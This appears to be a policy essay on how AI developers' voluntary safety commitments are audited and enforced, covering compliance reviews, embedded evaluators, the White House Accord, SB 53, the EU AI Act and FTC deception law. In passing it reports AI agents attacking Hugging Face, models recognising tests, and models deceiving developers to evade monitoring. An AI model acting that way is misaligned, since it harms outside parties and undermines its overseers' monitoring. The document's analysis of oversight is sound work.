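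Both companies also say they would stop in some circumstances, regardless of what their rivals did. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. As worded, these statements go further than Anthropic's 2023 pledge, which promised only a temporary pause. But test results could have triggered that pause, whereas the new statements depend on what the companies' leaders believe. thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei expects he would recognise the danger and then stop.

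## Audits, reporting and legal enforcement

Customers, recruits and journalists can punish a developer for breaking a commitment only if they know about the breach. They could learn of breaches from regular reports and independent audits, and a law could also impose fines.

### Reports on the Hiroshima code

For more than a year after the G7 issued its Hiroshima code, no organisation routinely asked companies whether they had taken the code's eleven actions. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, began asking in February 2025 through a voluntary questionnaire. Its seven parts cover topics such as how a company identifies risks, secures its systems and labels AI-generated content, and what safety research it funds. Companies answer in their own words, and the OECD posts the answers online and expects companies to update them every year.

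Twenty organisations answered in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a large group of Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC and NTT. Japan chaired the G7 when governments agreed the code. Meta and xAI did not take part, and staying out carried no penalty.

The OECD does not audit what companies write, so a reader can mostly verify only that a company made a claim. If a company answers that outside experts test its most capable models before release, a reader can look for those experts in the company's system cards and complain if the two accounts conflict. But the company need not say how long the experts had, what they found or whether anyone acted on it.

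The questionnaire could become more useful over time, because yearly answers would help establish when a practice started or stopped. Researchers had no such record when they scored the White House commitments. Written answers will still be harder to compare than the emissions data that King and Lenox used.

### What a compliance review involves

An outsider with access to internal records could check much more. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, describe how a reviewer could establish whether a developer follows its own framework. They distinguish this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework would keep people safe if the developer did follow it. A developer could pass a compliance review even if its framework is too weak to keep people safe.

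The reviewer first has to turn general sentences into things to check. One of their examples concerns a safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough, which has to remain accurate after release. The reviewer could check for five specific controls:

- two named members of staff monitor the safety case;
- the engineer on call has a procedure for escalating incidents;
- product managers have a system for sorting feedback from users;
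- staff review the possible threats every quarter;
- staff meet to discuss the safety case after each release.

A company either meets a control or does not. A whole framework could need many controls, so the reviewer tests a random sample. If a company has neglected 5 of its 100 controls, a reviewer who tests 20 will miss all five with a probability of C(95, 20) / C(100, 20), or about 32 per cent, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k controls from n. Testing 50 cuts that to about 3 per cent. Readers can therefore learn little from a clean report unless they know how much the reviewer tested.

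The proposal comes in three sizes.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and specialists |
| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes, public documents | Also internal process records and staff interviews | Also daily communications, system logs and test results |
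| Standard | The framework as written | A light set of controls | A full set of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| What a failure delays | Nothing | Certain actions, until the company complies in a few key areas | Certain actions, until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | Whenever the company likes | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

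Combining Big Four accounting firms with evaluation firms such as METR makes up for the weaknesses of each. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four highly for compliance work and poorly for knowledge of frontier AI, and they give evaluation firms the opposite ratings.

The source describes the costs of an outside review but gives no figures. The company pays the reviewer's fees, which rise with the time spent, and its managers and staff lose working hours to interviews. Lawyers may have to decide which documents the reviewer can see. Some of the cost is the same even for a narrow review, so it burdens small developers most. A company can save money by first reviewing itself and fixing the problems it finds.

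A review also creates security risks, because the reviewer may learn how the company protects its model weights. A study cited in the paper counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. The risk from any one review is hard to estimate from that figure, because the paper does not give the number of outsiders who had access over those years. But reviewers can also find security weaknesses before a thief does.

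The main benefit of a review would be better compliance. Research in other fields has found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. If AI companies' staff respond in the same way, compliance would improve before the review began. However, staff who fear retaliation may hide problems, and a reviewer who wants to keep a rich client may overlook them. Vague promises are hard for even an honest reviewer to check. For example, a reviewer could never find a breach of the line in Anthropic's 2025 policy that it "may also solicit external expert input".

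### Evaluators inside the companies

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator has access comparable to an employee's, and can watch training and talk to staff over a long period. Unlike a compliance reviewer, the evaluator can also look for dangers that the company's framework does not mention.

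The case for this kind of access rests on the summer's break-ins. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, well before that stage. A model can also do harm while only the developer's staff are using it, and some of the risk depends on how well the company monitors its models. Modern models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, which makes outside tests harder to interpret. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it gains from the practice it recommends, but its argument about timing is sound because testers who arrive just before release cannot catch an accident that happens earlier in development.

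Anthropic now has some evaluators in place. The first it named was the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), by 15 October the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

Accenture's work as an evaluator for Anthropic shows how hard independence is to secure. Under Anthropic's conditions, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that the two firms have run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have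 no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture has yearly revenue of around $70 billion and hardly depends on one client, but its partners could still prefer not to upset a company whose products they help to sell. Anthropic has discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding, which would remove this conflict.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to hire them, but he thinks the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, which was signed 17 days after Altman's pledge, and did not mention the pledge itself. If Mowshowitz is right, the Accord gave OpenAI an easier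 promise to measure itself against. A joint commitment that every company can accept may therefore weaken a stronger one that a single company has already made.

The terms that determine whether any of these evaluators changes a decision remain largely private. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the work may "not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. It proposes that a developer state its safety claims and that the evaluator try to disprove them, then report publicly. This would give outsiders something specific to follow up. For instance, a developer that claims its monitors cover every agent would have to let the evaluator look for agents the monitors miss.

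### The Accord's four layers and first dates

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extends outside checking to four more companies. The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length, sets out four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
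2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so the audit tests compliance rather than adequacy. If a developer designs its monitor to examine 1 per cent of what its agents do, an auditor can confirm that it does so and give a clean report. The board committee could ask for more, but the Accord does not require it to.

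The Accord initially set no dates, but the administration's AI task force and the signatories agreed on some when they met on 3 December. SpaceX attended because it has absorbed xAI, whose name is on the Accord. CNA published the central passages of the White House statement, and the entry on roadmaps comes from *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

| By | What the companies agreed to do |
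|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 December 2026 | Produce roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity risks |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord |

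As of early December 2026, none of these deadlines has passed, and the Accord sets no penalty for missing one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The deadlines at least make failure easier to see, because a company that has hired no auditor by New Year's Day will have missed a date it agreed to. In October, the same company could have said it was still working on hiring one.

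Faisal notes that no company has to complete an audit or finish putting the safeguards into practice by any particular date. The companies are also due to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards exist. An auditor could use that month to help write good standards, but would then have to judge the company against standards it had helped to write. A company could technically meet the hiring deadline with something close to the minimalist review, in which an accounting firm reads board minutes and the public learns only that it did so.

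The deadline for hiring auditors is also a weak test of the Accord's effect on Anthropic and OpenAI, because both had already pledged to bring in evaluators when they signed it. It is a better test for Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, if they had no comparable plans. But new state laws will make it hard to attribute even those companies' hiring to the Accord alone. New York's main law on frontier developers takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the deadline.

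### Promises that became legal duties

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, made much of what developers had already promised a legal requirement. Its strictest duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act covers a wider group, and its code of practice explains how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can comply.

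| Earlier promise | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Publish one, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days | Write one, follow it, and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Report on each significant new model (White House) | Publish a report by release day, with a summary of the risk assessments | Give the AI Office a detailed report, normally by release |
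| Have outside experts do part of the testing (White House) | State how far outsiders took part | Use qualified outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Protect unreleased model weights (White House) | Describe the protections in the framework and keep to them | Set a security goal and meet it |
| Share information about risks with governments (White House) | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
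| Hold back a model whose severe risks are too high (Seoul) | No separate duty | Go ahead only after judging the risks acceptable |
| Penalty (none) | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Californian law's most important provision requires a developer to comply with the framework it has published, which gives legal force to a document the company writes itself. A separate clause forbids materially false or misleading statements about how the company follows the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which no earlier promise had covered so clearly. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties under the law.

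The fines are small, since $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that the strictest duties cover. Under the EU's rules, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to impose a fine of €300 million on a company with a turnover of €10 billion. The code remains voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but a developer that does not sign has to show in some other way that it meets the Act.

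SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to evade monitoring can count without an injury, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone, so it may well have fallen outside California's reporting duty. The EU code fits the case better because its list includes serious cybersecurity breaches.

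New York's RAISE Act closely follows the Californian law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for safety audits, a duty that California had left out. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes the Illinois provision and adds that California has since passed laws creating a process to validate AI auditors. That process could help settle who is qualified to do the audits, since the Accord specifies neither the auditor nor the method.

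### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first well-known accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as "High" for cyber capability. Days later, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. OpenAI had released the model without them. If the framework did require them, the company had broken its own rules and therefore the law.

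OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous, though critics found it clear. The company said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to act alone over long periods, and that its tests indicated GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It also said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

No public enforcement action appears to have followed. The attorney general may have accepted OpenAI's reading, may still be investigating, or may have had more urgent work, but none of these would show that the accusation was wrong. A company that writes an ambiguous rule and then picks the reading that suits its release has a considerable advantage over an official who must prove a violation in court.

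The law did affect the argument. When British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, the company could say it was honouring them without explaining further. OpenAI had to explain what a particular sentence in its framework meant, knowing that a state lawyer might read the answer. The dispute also gives every developer a reason to make the next version of its framework more precise, or to promise less in it.

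### Broken promises as deception

A promise can have legal force in the United States even without an AI-specific law, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead.

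American privacy policies got much of their force this way. Most companies had no general federal duty to write one, but a company that published a policy and ignored it was misleading its customers. The FTC charged Facebook with breaking its privacy promises, and in 2011 the company settled by accepting an order governing its future conduct. The FTC later accused Facebook of violating that order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion. A first deception often leads only to an order, with a large fine following if the company violates the order.

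In AI safety, the rule works best for statements about the present. A developer that tells customers it tests every model for biological risks, but has skipped the test, has made a false statement of fact. A promise to pause in the future is harder to challenge, because the company may have meant it and later changed its mind, and it can withdraw the promise before the pause is due.

The FTC has dealt with withdrawn promises before. In 2004 it charged Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, with loosening its privacy policy and applying the new terms to data that customers had already given it. A company may change its terms for the future, but customers who relied on the old ones keep some protection. An equivalent is hard to find in AI safety, because nobody has yet given anything in return for a promise about the next model. A deception case over Anthropic's public withdrawal of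 its pause pledge would therefore be weak.

For deception law to apply, a safety promise also has to matter to consumers. The FTC presumes that explicit claims matter, but a company could reply that hardly any subscribers have read its safety framework. Business customers may care more, and separate laws protect investors from misleading statements. Deception law does little for the people most at risk from an engineered disease, who may never have bought anything from the company.

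States have similar laws. California's allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count violations by the number of people misled. Misleading 400 customers could therefore bring a penalty of up to $1 million, the largest fine for one violation of SB 53.

Reuters reported on 30 September 2026 that an official had confirmed an industry-wide FTC investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. According to Axios, it had already been under way for weeks. The FTC does not appear to have published its questions or said which law it thinks the companies may have broken. It could be examining safety claims, competition, harm to users or several of these, so the investigation is not yet evidence that the FTC will enforce voluntary commitments.

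According to Crowell & Moring, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also helps lead the task force that oversees the Accord. He could use what the FTC learns to press for better controls, since companies under investigation have good reason to cooperate. But he also belongs to an administration that wants the Accord to succeed, and a deception case against a signatory would make it harder to claim that it had.

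### Do promises prepare laws or postpone them?

Supporters of voluntary commitments say these commitments help bring about binding laws. Their best example is SB 53, which made the companies' own safety frameworks compulsory. Audits could become compulsory too. Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that contains many of the Accord's principles, including independent evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring.

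Critics say that voluntary commitments let governments put off legislation, and they can cite the United States as an example. More than three years after the White House called the companies' commitments a bridge to government action, Congress has not turned them into a general law on frontier developers. The Accord mentions legislation only as a later possibility. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interprets the Accord as a decision to stay with self-regulation. That interpretation fits Infosecurity Magazine's report that, when he signed the Accord, President Trump told AI companies to police themselves.

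Even without the Accord, there would most likely have been no law in autumn 2026. Trump had opposed new safety rules before he had an accord to offer instead, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Congress has also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, though companies' promises may have helped reduce the pressure for one.

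Lawmakers elsewhere did not slow down after voluntary commitments were made. The EU agreed on its AI Act five months after the first White House commitments. California's legislature passed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, three months after the Seoul commitments, although the governor vetoed it. These dates weaken the critics' claim that commitments postpone legislation in general, but they don't refute it, because these lawmakers may have started too early for the commitments to stop them.

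SB 1047 would have required yearly independent audits and prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The RAISE Act included a similar prohibition when New York's legislature first passed it, but the final version negotiated with the governor dropped it. SB 53 never had one. Both states kept the duties that leading developers had already shown they could meet, such as publishing a framework and a report on each model. They left out the duty to withhold dangerous models, although companies had promised that in Seoul as well.

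The voluntary commitments seem to have made it easier to pass a law, particularly a mild one. A developer that already publishes a safety framework loses little when publication becomes compulsory, and its support can help persuade a reluctant governor to sign a bill. The same developer has strong reason to resist a ban on release. Supporters can reply that SB 1047 failed while SB 53 became law, and that a mild law can become stricter, as happened when Illinois added audits.

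The Accord will soon provide another case. Companies that have hired auditors by January will find it harder to tell Congress that audits are impractical, which should help the FRONTIER Act, but they will also be able to argue that a law is unnecessary because they already have auditors.
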